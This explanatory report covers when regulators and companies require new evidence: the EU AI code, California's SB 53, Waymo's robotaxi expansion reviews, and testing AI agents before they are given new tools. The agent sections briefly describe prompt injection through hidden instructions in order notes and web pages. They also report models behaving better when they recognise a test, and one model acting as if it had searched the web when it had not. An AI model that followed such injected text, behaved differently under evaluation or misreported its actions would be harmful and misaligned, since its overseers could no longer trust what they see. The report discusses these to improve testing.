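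These developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to comply. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the code as voluntary in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. A developer that signs it writes a Model Report, which sets out the model's systemic risks and why the developer considers them acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification.

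Giving a model access to new tools can be grounds for an update under the code. The code's examples of grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or "affordances" (what its surroundings enable it to do). It lists further training, access to additional tools and more computing power when the model runs as causes of such a change. Other grounds are a material change in how products use the model, a serious incident, and new findings that cast doubt on earlier evaluations.

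A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* describes this reassessment as part of a longer cycle that starts with lighter tests during development and continues with monitoring after release. For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model and its affordances haven't changed.

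The tool trigger applies to the model's developer. The European Commission's text limits the safety chapter to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". A developer should consider the systems that customers can foreseeably build with its model, but it doesn't update its report each time a customer grants a permission. OpenAI develops models and also sells agents that run on them. If it gave all its agents a powerful new tool, it would have to ask whether the tool materially changed the systemic risk, but it wouldn't have to ask this if one customer switched on an existing tool for its own agent.

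California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them.

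SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report. One developer could count new tools, while another could count only further training. The published criteria have some force, because the state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. But the law lets developers choose criteria that rarely apply.

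### One permission under five sets of rules

Suppose an online retailer has a customer service agent that can read accounts and answer questions. The retailer then lets it edit account records, including email addresses, and changes nothing else. A stranger might now persuade the agent to put a new email address on someone else's account, then reset the password and place orders with the saved card. Before the change, the stranger might have obtained private information but couldn't have taken over the account.

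| Rules | Do they demand new evidence for this change? | Who would have to supply it if they applied |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, because ordinary customer service isn't high-risk | The provider, or the retailer if it had become the provider |
| FDA change plans | No, because the agent isn't a medical device | The device's manufacturer |
| US bank guidance | No. SR 26-2 excludes agents, and the OCC framework applies to banks | A bank, if an OCC examiner asked |
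| EU code of practice | No, because the retailer changed a system and not a model | The model's developer |
| California's SB 53 | No, because nobody released a new or modified frontier model | The model's developer |

None of these rules requires the retailer to test anything. Other laws still apply, such as European data protection law, which requires a company to keep personal data secure and in some cases to review an earlier risk assessment when the risk changes. But those duties apply because the company handles personal data, not because the agent has a new ability to act.

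At a bank, the edit would fit the OCC's description of a change worth reassessing, since it widens the agent's permissions and a customer might not notice a false address for weeks. A careful bank would test the edit, but the framework would also allow a bank in a hurry to decide that the change wasn't material and make it without testing.

The answer probably wouldn't change in a hospital. US law excludes software for administrative support, such as billing and scheduling, from the definition of a medical device, so an agent that edits patients' billing accounts is outside the FDA's device rules, even though the hospital's diagnostic software is covered.

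Under the AI Act, an agent that helps a public office decide who qualifies for benefits is already high-risk. If the office gave it write access, the agent could alter the records behind those decisions. That change would be a substantial modification if the provider hadn't planned for it and it weakened human oversight. The office would then become the provider under Article 25 and need a new conformity assessment, once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. But the office would be the first to judge whether oversight had weakened, and it would probably also be the one that wanted the agent to have write access.

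The gap arises because most of these rules depend on facts that granting a permission doesn't change. The AI Act's rules depend mainly on a system's purpose, the FDA's on its medical function and SB 53's on the release of a model. The retailer's agent has the same purpose and model as before, but it can now do more damage by mistake. Only the OCC's framework and the EU code treat a wider power to act as a reason to reassess a system.

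### Lists and judgment

An advantage of a closed list of changes, like California's seven for robotaxis, is that an outsider can check whether a change is on it. For example, anyone with the permit and the new service map can see whether a company has entered a new area. But deciding whether a change "materially" affects risk requires information that usually only the company has.

Companies can work around a list by making the starting point broad or by choosing a change just short of the threshold. Lists also go out of date. The 2011 definition of a bank model suited credit scoring but left out software that acts, and when the agencies rewrote the guidance, they excluded that software instead of extending the definition. Thresholds for computing power can also miss changes to what an agent can do. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose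 model generally becomes a provider of that model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Giving an agent access to a payment system uses no training compute, so it would not reach that threshold.

A test that relies on judgment can cover changes that nobody predicted, and it spares a company from retesting an agent after someone corrects a typo in its instructions. But the person applying the test often works for the company that wants the change, knows that a finding of "material" will mean delay, and may never have to show their reasoning to anyone outside the company.

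In 2010 the medical device manufacturer Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth to treat the bile ducts, after deciding that the redesign didn't need a new FDA clearance. The FDA disagreed and asked for an application in 2014. By then, US hospitals had begun to link outbreaks of drug-resistant infection to duodenoscopes. Other manufacturers' scopes spread infections too, so the redesign can't explain all of them, and an earlier FDA review might not have found the problem. But Olympus's decision delayed that review by about four years.

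Several of these rules reduce this conflict of interest but still rely on the company's judgment. SR 11-7 gave the decision to staff with no stake in the outcome. SB 53 makes large developers publish their criteria, so outsiders can at least compare them with what the developer does. An FDA change plan goes further, because the company proposes the list but the regulator can reject it, and the pass marks are fixed before the results come in.

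A fixed date for review is another safeguard, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a change matters. It can also catch the combined effect of many changes that each fall below a trigger. The EU code has its six-month update, and SR 11-7 had its annual review. The 2024 safety policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for a comprehensive assessment after a large jump in capability or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

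The case for a short list is stronger for agents than the existing rules imply, because the risky permissions are fairly easy to name in advance. A company could require new evidence whenever an agent first becomes able to change records, send messages outside the company, move money or act without a person's approval. It could leave other changes to judgment, as long as someone other than the agent's builder does the judging. The list would still miss some dangerous edits, such as a new instruction that leads the agent to use an old permission in a new way. But it would have covered the retailer's change, so the retailer would have had to test the agent before a stranger tried it.

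## Gathering evidence before a robotaxi enters a new city or road type

Regulators see only part of the evidence behind a robotaxi expansion. The company does the testing and decides whether the results are good enough. Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it makes that decision.

### Waymo's readiness review

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the review Waymo holds before it lets a new combination of software, vehicle and territory run without a driver. All nine authors work for Waymo. The review has twelve acceptance criteria, and Waymo (2026) still referred readers to them in September.

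| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have finished analyzing and fixing them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements, and how much risk remains where it doesn't |
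| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car avoids crashes in test scenarios where another road user causes the conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, slows traffic or gets stranded |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys the traffic laws that apply |
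| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | How the car handles situations that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with known bugs, judged by the worst harm each could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behavior, and whether staff resolve them on time |
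| Field safety | Whether the company can spot new hazards in service and act on them, if necessary by suspending the service |

Two of the criteria compare the car with human drivers. For collision avoidance, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is already watching the danger, a stricter standard than the average motorist. For predicted collision risk, it uses crash rates from real human driving, adjusted for the setting. Its prediction for the car combines actual collisions with simulated ones. For example, if a test car narrowly misses a cyclist, engineers can rerun the event in simulation to estimate how likely a collision was.

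Other criteria assess the company's work rather than the car's driving. The system safety criterion depends partly on whether engineers have completed their hazard analyses, and the field safety criterion on whether the monitoring program is working well. A car could drive well in every test and still fail the review because the analysis of a known hazard was incomplete.

Waymo's internal review depends on what Favarò and colleagues call the context: the vehicle and its use, the domain, the locations and the size of the deployment. Context affects which hazard analyses engineers choose, how many requirements the release must meet and how the company sets its targets. California's list of seven changes leaves out fleet size, so Waymo's review is broader than the law on this point.

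Separate reviews also check whether the company's operations and incident response can support a new type of service. The paper gives the move onto freeways as an example. A new sensor suite or vehicle model may prompt further reviews.

Each criterion has an owner, a specialist who proposes targets for it. The company's Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation starts. Each owner writes a report on the new release, and a steering committee of senior technical and management staff examines the reports and drafts a recommendation. The board then makes the decision.

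The board can approve a release with limits attached:

- It can leave a difficult condition, such as denser fog, out of the domain.
- It can spread the rollout over time and watch whether the cars perform as predicted.
- It can cap the miles the fleet may drive.
- It can give one city a smaller share of those miles than another. The same rain limit might apply in two cities, for instance, but one may get much more heavy rain.

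Favarò and colleagues don't set passing thresholds. They argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing more precisely which metrics to use. They also give no formula for combining the twelve results; the board makes an overall judgment. No criterion automatically takes priority, although they note that single events have blocked deployments in the past.

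This is therefore Waymo's own account of how it judges itself. A separate internal team writes and challenges its safety case, which reduces the risk that specialists approve their own methods. Fixing targets before an evaluation is also a safeguard. But while the FDA can see the targets in a manufacturer's change plan, outsiders can't see Waymo's, so they can't tell whether a release passed easily, passed narrowly or benefited from a relaxed target.

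### From first drive to public rides

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*, which announced driverless operation in five cities in November 2025, describes the approach to every new city as consistent. With the stages that local reporters have observed, the procedure looks like this:

1. Staff drive the cars by hand while the sensors record the streets.
2. The software takes over the driving, with a trained specialist in the driver's seat who can intervene.
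3. Waymo compares the car's performance with a "proven baseline" and looks for local features that cause trouble.
4. Engineers refine the software where necessary, check the changes in simulation and on real roads, and include them in a regular software release.
5. The company removes the specialist and offers rides to employees.
6. The public starts riding, usually beginning with people who have signed up.

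The middle stages overlap because engineers can only find local problems while the cars are driving. These stages also rely on earlier work. For example, Waymo tested its then-new Jaguar in simulation and on closed courses before specialists took it onto San Francisco's streets (Waymo, 2022).

Waymo took about a year to go from testing in Denver to carrying the public. It began testing and collecting 3D data on the city's streets in September 2025, according to *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026). In July 2026, *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported that driverless operation was still a few weeks away. By August 21, dozens of Waymo's Ojai vehicles had been carrying employees for more than a month, often driving empty between trips. Public rides began in September, when *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (Waymo, 2026) put the company's total at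 14 cities.

Other cities were at different stages at the same time. In July, Waymo's test cars in Charlotte still had specialists aboard (WSOC-TV, *Specialists behind the wheel as Waymo tests driverless tech in Charlotte*, 2026). *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reported the start of driverless testing there in October. In Dallas, Waymo carried nearly 150,000 riders from its interest list before it opened the service to everyone (Waymo, 2026).

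Testing also returns to an earlier stage when a company introduces a new vehicle model. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to remove specialists from its cars in four new cities, but it had only begun to drive the Hyundai IONIQ 5 autonomously, with a specialist present.

Frequent problems are easy to find during the specialist stage. If the software hesitates at a confusing junction every morning, engineers will have many examples within weeks. It's harder to judge what would have happened if a specialist hadn't taken the wheel, so Waymo has to estimate that in simulation. The comparison with a baseline is also hard for outsiders to judge, because Waymo's announcement doesn't define the baseline or specify how large a gap would delay a launch.

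Employee rides test the whole service without a person ready to take over, but they cover too few miles to establish a crash rate. Thirty cars each driving 100 miles a day for two months would cover 180,000 miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) estimates that Waymo reported about 5.6 crashes per million miles in four established cities, though many of those crashes were presumably minor. At that rate, the employee rides in this example would result in about one crash on average, and California's legal minimum of 25,000 test miles would result in about 0.14.

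By the time the public can ride, the company knows a good deal about how its cars handle ordinary driving in the new city, but it has very little direct evidence of how often they will crash there. It relies on its record elsewhere to estimate that.

### What freeways added

A car at 65 mph has about three and a half times the kinetic energy of the same car at 35 mph. Stopping when something goes wrong is also less reliable on a freeway, because a car stopped in a lane is itself a hazard. Waymo's preparation concentrated on both problems.

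Freeway testing followed the same order as testing in a new city but took longer. According to Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024), the company had driven trucks and cars for millions of freeway miles with a specialist present before it began driverless trips for employees in Phoenix.

Some freeway hazards are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Waymo used a closed course to stage such hazards, including an overturned car and a motorcyclist riding between lanes, according to Government Technology's *Waymo Expands Robotaxis to Bay Area Interstates, Airports*. Engineers then replayed these events and others from real roads in simulation, changing one variable at a time. They could, for instance, move the overturned car closer to a bend or make the motorcyclist faster to find where the software failed. They also generated scenarios that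 had never happened.

Waymo also tested a computer failure. The car has two computer systems, and if one crashes, the other takes over and drives to an exit. A backup that only stopped the car would be enough on many city streets but not in the fast lane of Highway 101.

eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reported that Waymo also worked with the California Highway Patrol. This kind of preparation addresses a risk that no driving test measures, which is that officers won't know how to approach a driverless car stopped on a freeway, whom to call or how to get it out of the way.

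Staged tests are limited to hazards that somebody has thought of. Simulation helps by producing thousands of variations, but mostly on events that engineers have seen or imagined. Despite this preparation, robotaxis later failed in freeway construction zones.

### A human benchmark for each place and hour

To claim that its cars are safer than human drivers in a new setting, a company needs to know how often humans crash there, and those rates vary widely. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) summarizes two peer-reviewed studies by the company's researchers, one of which covers the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national average was about three times Boston's rate and about a third of Memphis's.

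Suppose, using invented rates in roughly those proportions, that human drivers nationally are involved in 12 fatal crashes per billion miles on surface streets and a robotaxi fleet is involved in 8.

| Human benchmark | Human rate per billion miles | The fleet's rate of 8, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| National average | 12 | One-third lower |
| A city like Boston | 4 | Twice as high |
| A city like Memphis | 34 | About three-quarters lower |

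In the Boston-like city, each mile the company's cars took over from a local driver would carry double the risk of a fatal crash. A company that relied on the national figure could enter the city believing it was saving lives.

The local benchmark is too lenient in cities where driving is dangerous. In a city like Memphis, a fleet with a death rate of 30 would beat the local drivers, even though its rate was two and a half times the national average. Replacing those drivers would still reduce deaths, but few people would call the fleet safe. Waymo's collision avoidance tests partly guard against this because they compare the system with an attentive driver, however bad the local drivers are.

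The human rate of fatal crashes also varied by road type. Across the 50 areas, it was 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. A company that compared its freeway driving with the human rate on surface streets would therefore make its cars look much safer than they were.

Extending a service into the night also changes the human crash rate it is compared with. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) combined crash records with traffic volumes to estimate human crash rates by hour and day. Between midnight and 4 a.m., the human rate was 2 to 5 times the general average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times on weekends. Those hours account for only 1.5% of human driving, so they barely affect the average, but their share of Waymo's driving is four times as large.

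Using benchmarks matched for place and time, the researchers estimated that Waymo was involved in 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than human drivers would have been. More than half of the difference came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Those hours are unusually dangerous because people drive tired or drunk, which software doesn't do. A daytime-only service would probably offer a smaller advantage over human drivers, even with identical cars.

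IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from a research institute funded by insurers, made a similar comparison for city streets, between Waymo and human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways in that period, and that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. It added that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are inside to get hurt, which can lower their injury rate even if the driving is no safer. The study is therefore stronger evidence for expanding to more surface streets than for expanding to freeways.

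### How far evidence carries to a new city

Waymo argues that it can expand rapidly because it has built a "generalizable Driver", software whose skills work in places it has never been. Waymo says the local features that need special attention are "becoming fewer with every city". When engineers fix a problem in one city, the rest of the fleet gets the fix through a software release. If this is right, the fifteenth city should need much less new evidence than the second.

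Crash rates by city give this argument some support. By December 2025, Waymo was reporting its own rates of crashes in which an airbag deployed, along with local human benchmarks. The human benchmark ranged from 1.23 per million miles in Los Angeles to 2.77 in Atlanta, where Waymo had opened that year. Waymo's own rates ranged only from 0.23 to 0.32, with the lowest in Atlanta. If the cars had struggled with unfamiliar streets, Atlanta's rate would probably have been higher. Waymo had driven fewer miles there than in the cities where it started earlier, so the Atlanta rate is less certain.

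The IIHS results are more mixed. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin, then its newest city, it was 4% above. The Austin sample was small, and all four cities together had only 64 such crashes in driverless operation, so a few crashes could have changed the Austin result. The difference between Phoenix and San Francisco is still a reason not to assume that a new city will get the average benefit.

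Jang approached the question as an insurer would. An insurer that has to set a price for a city with little driving experience typically blends the city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

estimate = Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average rate)

Here Z is the weight given to the city's own record. It starts at zero in a new city and rises toward 1 as miles accumulate. Jang used 648 crashes that Waymo reported to federal regulators between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Phoenix had about 47 million of those miles, but its weight was only 0.46. Austin had 7 million and a weight of 0.12. These figures imply that a city needs roughly 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of the estimate.

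For a new city, the insurer has little to use except the average from other cities. Jang tested this approach by leaving out each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from a single rate for the other three. The predictions were bad, especially for Phoenix. Reported crashes ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin.

That range probably exaggerates the real differences. Jang didn't have each city's mileage for the study period, so Jang estimated it by dividing the total according to each city's share of Waymo's miles since the service began. This probably gives too few recent miles to Austin, a young and growing market, and too many to Phoenix, the oldest. The crash counts also include minor incidents, and Jang didn't adjust them for how dangerous each city is for human drivers.

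A better method might rely most on data from the cities that resemble the new one. Jang scored cities on their road layouts, pedestrians and human crash history, and found Boston closest to San Francisco, and Denver closest to Austin. With only four cities, these scores didn't reliably improve the predictions. In simulations, Jang found that detecting an advantage with any confidence would take about twelve cities. Waymo now serves more than that, so researchers may soon be able to test whether its experience transfers better between similar cities.

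Until then, the uncertainty is wide. Jang's model gave a 95% range of 0.2 to 3.9 reported crashes per million miles for Denver, and less than 0.1 to more than 11 for Miami. Its central estimates for new cities were all below the rates in the four existing ones, so they look too optimistic, but the wide ranges are reasonable because data from four cities provides little evidence about another.

Averages also hide how a car handles particular situations. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about thirty years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in any specific situation, and that a low overall crash rate doesn't excuse handling one of them badly.

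Nearly every American driver knows the law against passing a school bus that has stopped with its lights flashing, but Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin did so repeatedly in the autumn of 2025. Waymo updated its software in November and issued a recall on December 10, but cameras recorded another violation in January. By then the cars had committed 24 violations in Austin. Waymo responded that its cars had far fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers did, and that its cars' behavior around buses had improved since the update.

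Koopman estimated that Waymo's violation rate was many times that of Austin's human drivers. The estimate overstates the gap because it compares violations per vehicle instead of per mile, and a robotaxi covers far more miles in a day than a private car. Koopman's larger point doesn't depend on the estimate. Two attempted fixes had failed in a situation that engineers could easily have anticipated, and Waymo's criteria already covered traffic laws before the incidents began.

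It's less clear that the cars made this mistake because they were in a new city. Phoenix and San Francisco have school buses too. Austin's buses carry cameras that catch drivers who pass them, so the same mistake could have gone unrecorded elsewhere. Koopman suspects a recent software change. If so, the old miles were weak evidence because the cars had driven most of them with other software versions, rather than because the city was different. Favarò and colleagues include data from earlier releases in the review only where those releases "remain behaviorally relevant", but outsiders can't see how Waymo decides which releases qualify.

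The carpool-lane and floodwater incidents in Texas are better evidence that experience with local hazards transfers poorly between cities. Years of driving in Phoenix or San Francisco can provide little preparation for a Texas flash flood. Snow may be a similar case. San Antonio Observer's *Waymo Launches Freeway Robotaxi Rides For First Time* noted that regulators were watching how such cars would perform outside the Sun Belt, and that test is now closer in Denver and Detroit.

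Both sides are probably right about different kinds of driving. Cars practice keeping their distance, changing lanes and yielding to pedestrians in every city, so evidence about those skills carries over well, and those skills largely determine the crash rate. Local conditions such as a reversible lane or a flooded underpass may barely affect that rate until a car meets one. A company entering a new city could therefore reasonably rely on its existing record for ordinary driving and use its test miles to check how its cars handle what is different there, working from a list drawn up with the local police, schools and road agencies.

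If the cars handle something on that list badly, the company can exclude it from the domain until they improve. Koopman proposed doing this with school buses, whose routes and stop times districts publish in advance. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo declined.

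## Gathering evidence before an agent gets new tools, data or tasks

Waymo spent about a year driving in Denver before it carried the public there. A company that wants to give an agent a new permission can gather evidence faster, because it can rerun old conversations and let the agent work on a copy of a database. But for most agents no rule sets a minimum amount of testing, so the company decides how much to do.

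The online retailer from the earlier example wants to let its customer service agent edit accounts as well as read them. Before allowing this, the retailer's team can test the agent on past cases, replay logged work, run the agent in shadow mode, attack it, or have a person approve each edit.

### Tests built from past work

For a task test, the team collects past requests, writes down the right outcome for each and counts how often the agent reaches it. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilots. Five had built such a test set, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Deciding on the right answers takes the most effort. In regulated fields, where public data is scarce, some teams spent months collecting and labeling cases.

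A test set built from the agent's own history lacks the evidence the retailer needs most. If the agent could only read accounts, its logs contain no edits. The team can partly fill this gap with requests that human staff handled, such as last year's address changes.

Replay also starts from real work, but it doesn't need a right answer for every case. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses it on new models:

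1. Take a random sample of recent conversations.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior.

OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and can then check the forecast against what happens. A team could follow the same steps when it changes an agent's permissions instead of its model.

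OpenAI's forecasts correctly predicted whether a misbehavior would become more or less common in 84% of cases where its real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that rates would stay the same. The largest error was for a model using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product.

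One advantage of replay over an ordinary test is that models have more trouble recognizing it. This matters because a model that behaves better when it detects a test will score too well on a standard evaluation. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

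Tools make replay harder, because an agent's next step depends on what the last tool returned. *PRISM* (2026), which describes a testing system for customer service agents, uses tool replies written in advance, so it tests the agent's instructions but not the tools. A language model could instead invent replies that fit the scenario. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test for phone agents, is more realistic because it gives every simulated call its own database, and the agent's five card tools run real commands on it. A lookup can fail, return several cards or return data that contradicts the caller. With a similar setup, the retailer could compare its records before and after each test and count the wrong edits.

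Invented replies can be convincing if the simulator has enough to work from. OpenAI tested this by drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff and having a model guess which of two versions was real. The model picked the simulated version as the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services. Few companies keep records that complete, and even a plausible reply may differ from the one the real system would have given.

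Replay is weakest for the kind of change the retailer is considering. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances", and permission to edit accounts is such a change. Replay can also miss rare disasters, since a failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of one million.

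### Tests on live requests and deliberate attacks

In shadow mode, the agent reads current requests and records the edits it would make without changing any accounts, while an employee handles each request as usual. The team then compares the agent's proposed edits with the employee's. This measures how often the agent and the staff agree, including on unusual requests that nobody would have thought to put in a test. Shadow mode saves no labor while it runs, and someone has to review the disagreements, because the employee may have made the mistake.

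Shadow mode provides little evidence about what happens after the first action. If the agent proposes a new address but the employee asks for proof of identity, the conversation continues from the employee's request, and the team never learns what the agent would have done next. Waymo has the same problem when a specialist takes the wheel. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed used a related arrangement, in which the agent investigated faults and wrote bug reports for engineers but couldn't change the live systems.

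Most customers are honest, so ordinary requests are a poor test of security. To test it, the team needs people or software to attack the agent. A tester might pose as a customer who has lost access to an old email account, or hide an instruction in an order note that the agent will read. This produces a list of attacks that worked and perhaps a success rate. The work takes time and skill, and the team has to repeat it after each fix. A low success rate is only weak evidence that the agent is secure, because real attackers can change their methods when one fails. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests, monitoring and replay, and discusses the limits of each.

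In a supervised trial, the agent has the new permission, but a person must approve each edit. Unlike shadow mode, this lets the team see how customers respond to the agent's edits. The team can also measure how often reviewers reject or correct them. Reviewing 500 edits a day at 30 seconds each would take about four hours of staff time.

The weak point is the reviewer, who may start approving edits without reading them after a few hundred correct ones. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls this "meaningless rubber stamping". The approval rate then rises whether or not the agent has improved. The team could check for this by inserting some edits it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. The trial may also end earlier than the team intended if users can turn on auto-approve.

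### Why a pass with the old tools may not hold

Suppose the retailer's agent passed every test while it could only read accounts. When it misunderstood a request, it gave a wrong answer, which the customer might question. Once it can edit accounts, the same misunderstanding can produce a wrong record that the customer never sees.

Tools also create risks in combination. An agent can't leak much if it can read private files but has no way to send anything out, or if it can send email but has no access to private information. With both tools, it can send a customer's records to a stranger. Testing each tool by itself would miss this risk.

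A new tool can also expose the agent to hostile text, or make the hostile text it already reads more dangerous. With the edit permission, an instruction hidden in an order note could now make the agent change an account. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses that security researchers found in Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, in 2025. Malicious text on a web page could work as a command, and some web addresses could extract data from services that the user had connected. Such an attack enters through one tool and does its damage through another, so a test from before the user connected those services would have provided almost no evidence about it.

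New tools also tend to make tasks longer, and good results on short tasks are weak evidence about long ones. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a five-step task correctly 95% of the time, but a fifty-step task only about 60% of the time. The real decline may be smaller because agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes.

### Nubank's card agent

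A clean experiment would change only the tools and keep the model, instructions and requests the same. The Brazilian digital bank Nubank came fairly close to this as it expanded an agent that helps customers with their cards. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of the agent that served real customers.

| Version | Model | Main change |
|---|---|---|
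| 1 | GPT-4.1 | Tools for looking up a customer's delivery |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 | Card selection, and a safeguard against recent duplicate reissues |
| 3 | GPT-5.1 | New instructions on routing, personalization and brevity |
| 4 | GPT-5.2 | Tools to look up and update the customer's delivery address |

The fourth version gained much the same power the retailer wants to give its agent. For each version, the researchers compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones, in which a program called Snowglobe played the customer and generated the tools' replies. A model graded both sets for five kinds of failure, including failed card reissues and missing checks on the customer's input. The versions' scores in simulation correlated strongly with their scores in real use.

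This correlation is encouraging for teams that want to rank versions before customers use them, but it is based on only four versions. The version with the address tools also ran on a new model, so the results don't isolate the effect of the tools.

Nubank then replaced this agent with one that handles a wider range of card requests. The team tested revisions in simulation against a criterion it had set in advance, and compared the new agent with the old one on real customers. The share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points. Customer satisfaction rose by 36.69 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

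Nubank later chose a different model for the new agent after more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The switch raised the share of sessions finished without human help by 8.82 percentage points, more than the wider scope and revised instructions had. Changing the model can therefore hide the effect of changing the tools.

Both of Nubank's live measures also track service rather than safety. If the agent changes a customer's address wrongly, the customer may still leave the chat satisfied, and the session counts as a success. When the team screened revisions of the new agent, it looked at unnecessary transfers to human staff, a measure that favors agents doing more by themselves. Before letting an agent edit accounts, a company would also want a count of wrong and fraudulent edits.

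Two of the study's sixteen authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, so the study's estimate that simulation made development 4.8 times faster is partly a vendor's claim about its own product. The live comparisons are stronger evidence because they depended on what customers did.

### What companies do and what they disclose

Pan and colleagues give one of the more detailed accounts of ordinary practice, based on interviews and an online survey that ran from July to October 2025. The survey received 306 responses, and they focused on the 86 about agents in use or in pilots. Staufer and colleagues recorded what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025.

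| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| 74% had people check the agent's output, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules | 31 survey answers, with more than one choice allowed |
| 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened | 60 survey answers |
| 15 of 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers | Interviews |
| 25 of 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests | Public documents and developers' comments |
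| 23 of 30 had no public information on third-party testing | Public documents and developers' comments |

The 74% figure is based on only 31 answers, so sampling error alone would allow anything from about 57% to 86%. The researchers also recruited through events linked to Berkeley and through professional networks, so their respondents may take more interest in good engineering than most. The survey figures describe testing in general, not retesting after a settings change.

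Many teams reduced the need for evidence by limiting what could go wrong. They launched to employees first, or ran automatic checks in a sandbox before an agent's changes reached live systems. The interviewed teams prioritized accuracy over security and relied on restrictions such as read-only access to keep their agents safe. When such a team gives its agent write access, it removes one of its main defenses and may have no security tests to replace it.

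The Index measures disclosure, so some of the 25 developers may have run tests and kept the results private. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety document about the agent itself rather than the model behind it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had published capability results for nine. HubSpot, which sells tools for building office agents, names an outside firm that ran penetration tests but gives no method or results, so a customer can't tell what the tests covered.

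Responsibility is also split, since companies that sell agent builders often leave the safeguards to their customers. Staufer and colleagues point out that the seller can't anticipate every use, while the customer can't inspect the model. The retailer knows what its agent's new permission is for but has little evidence of its own about how the model behaves when someone tries to trick it.

### Proposals to tie scope to evidence

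Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a governance framework for AI agents on January 22, 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes it as the world's first written specifically for agents. The framework advises companies to assess and limit risks at the start, make people meaningfully accountable, build in technical controls and help users act responsibly.

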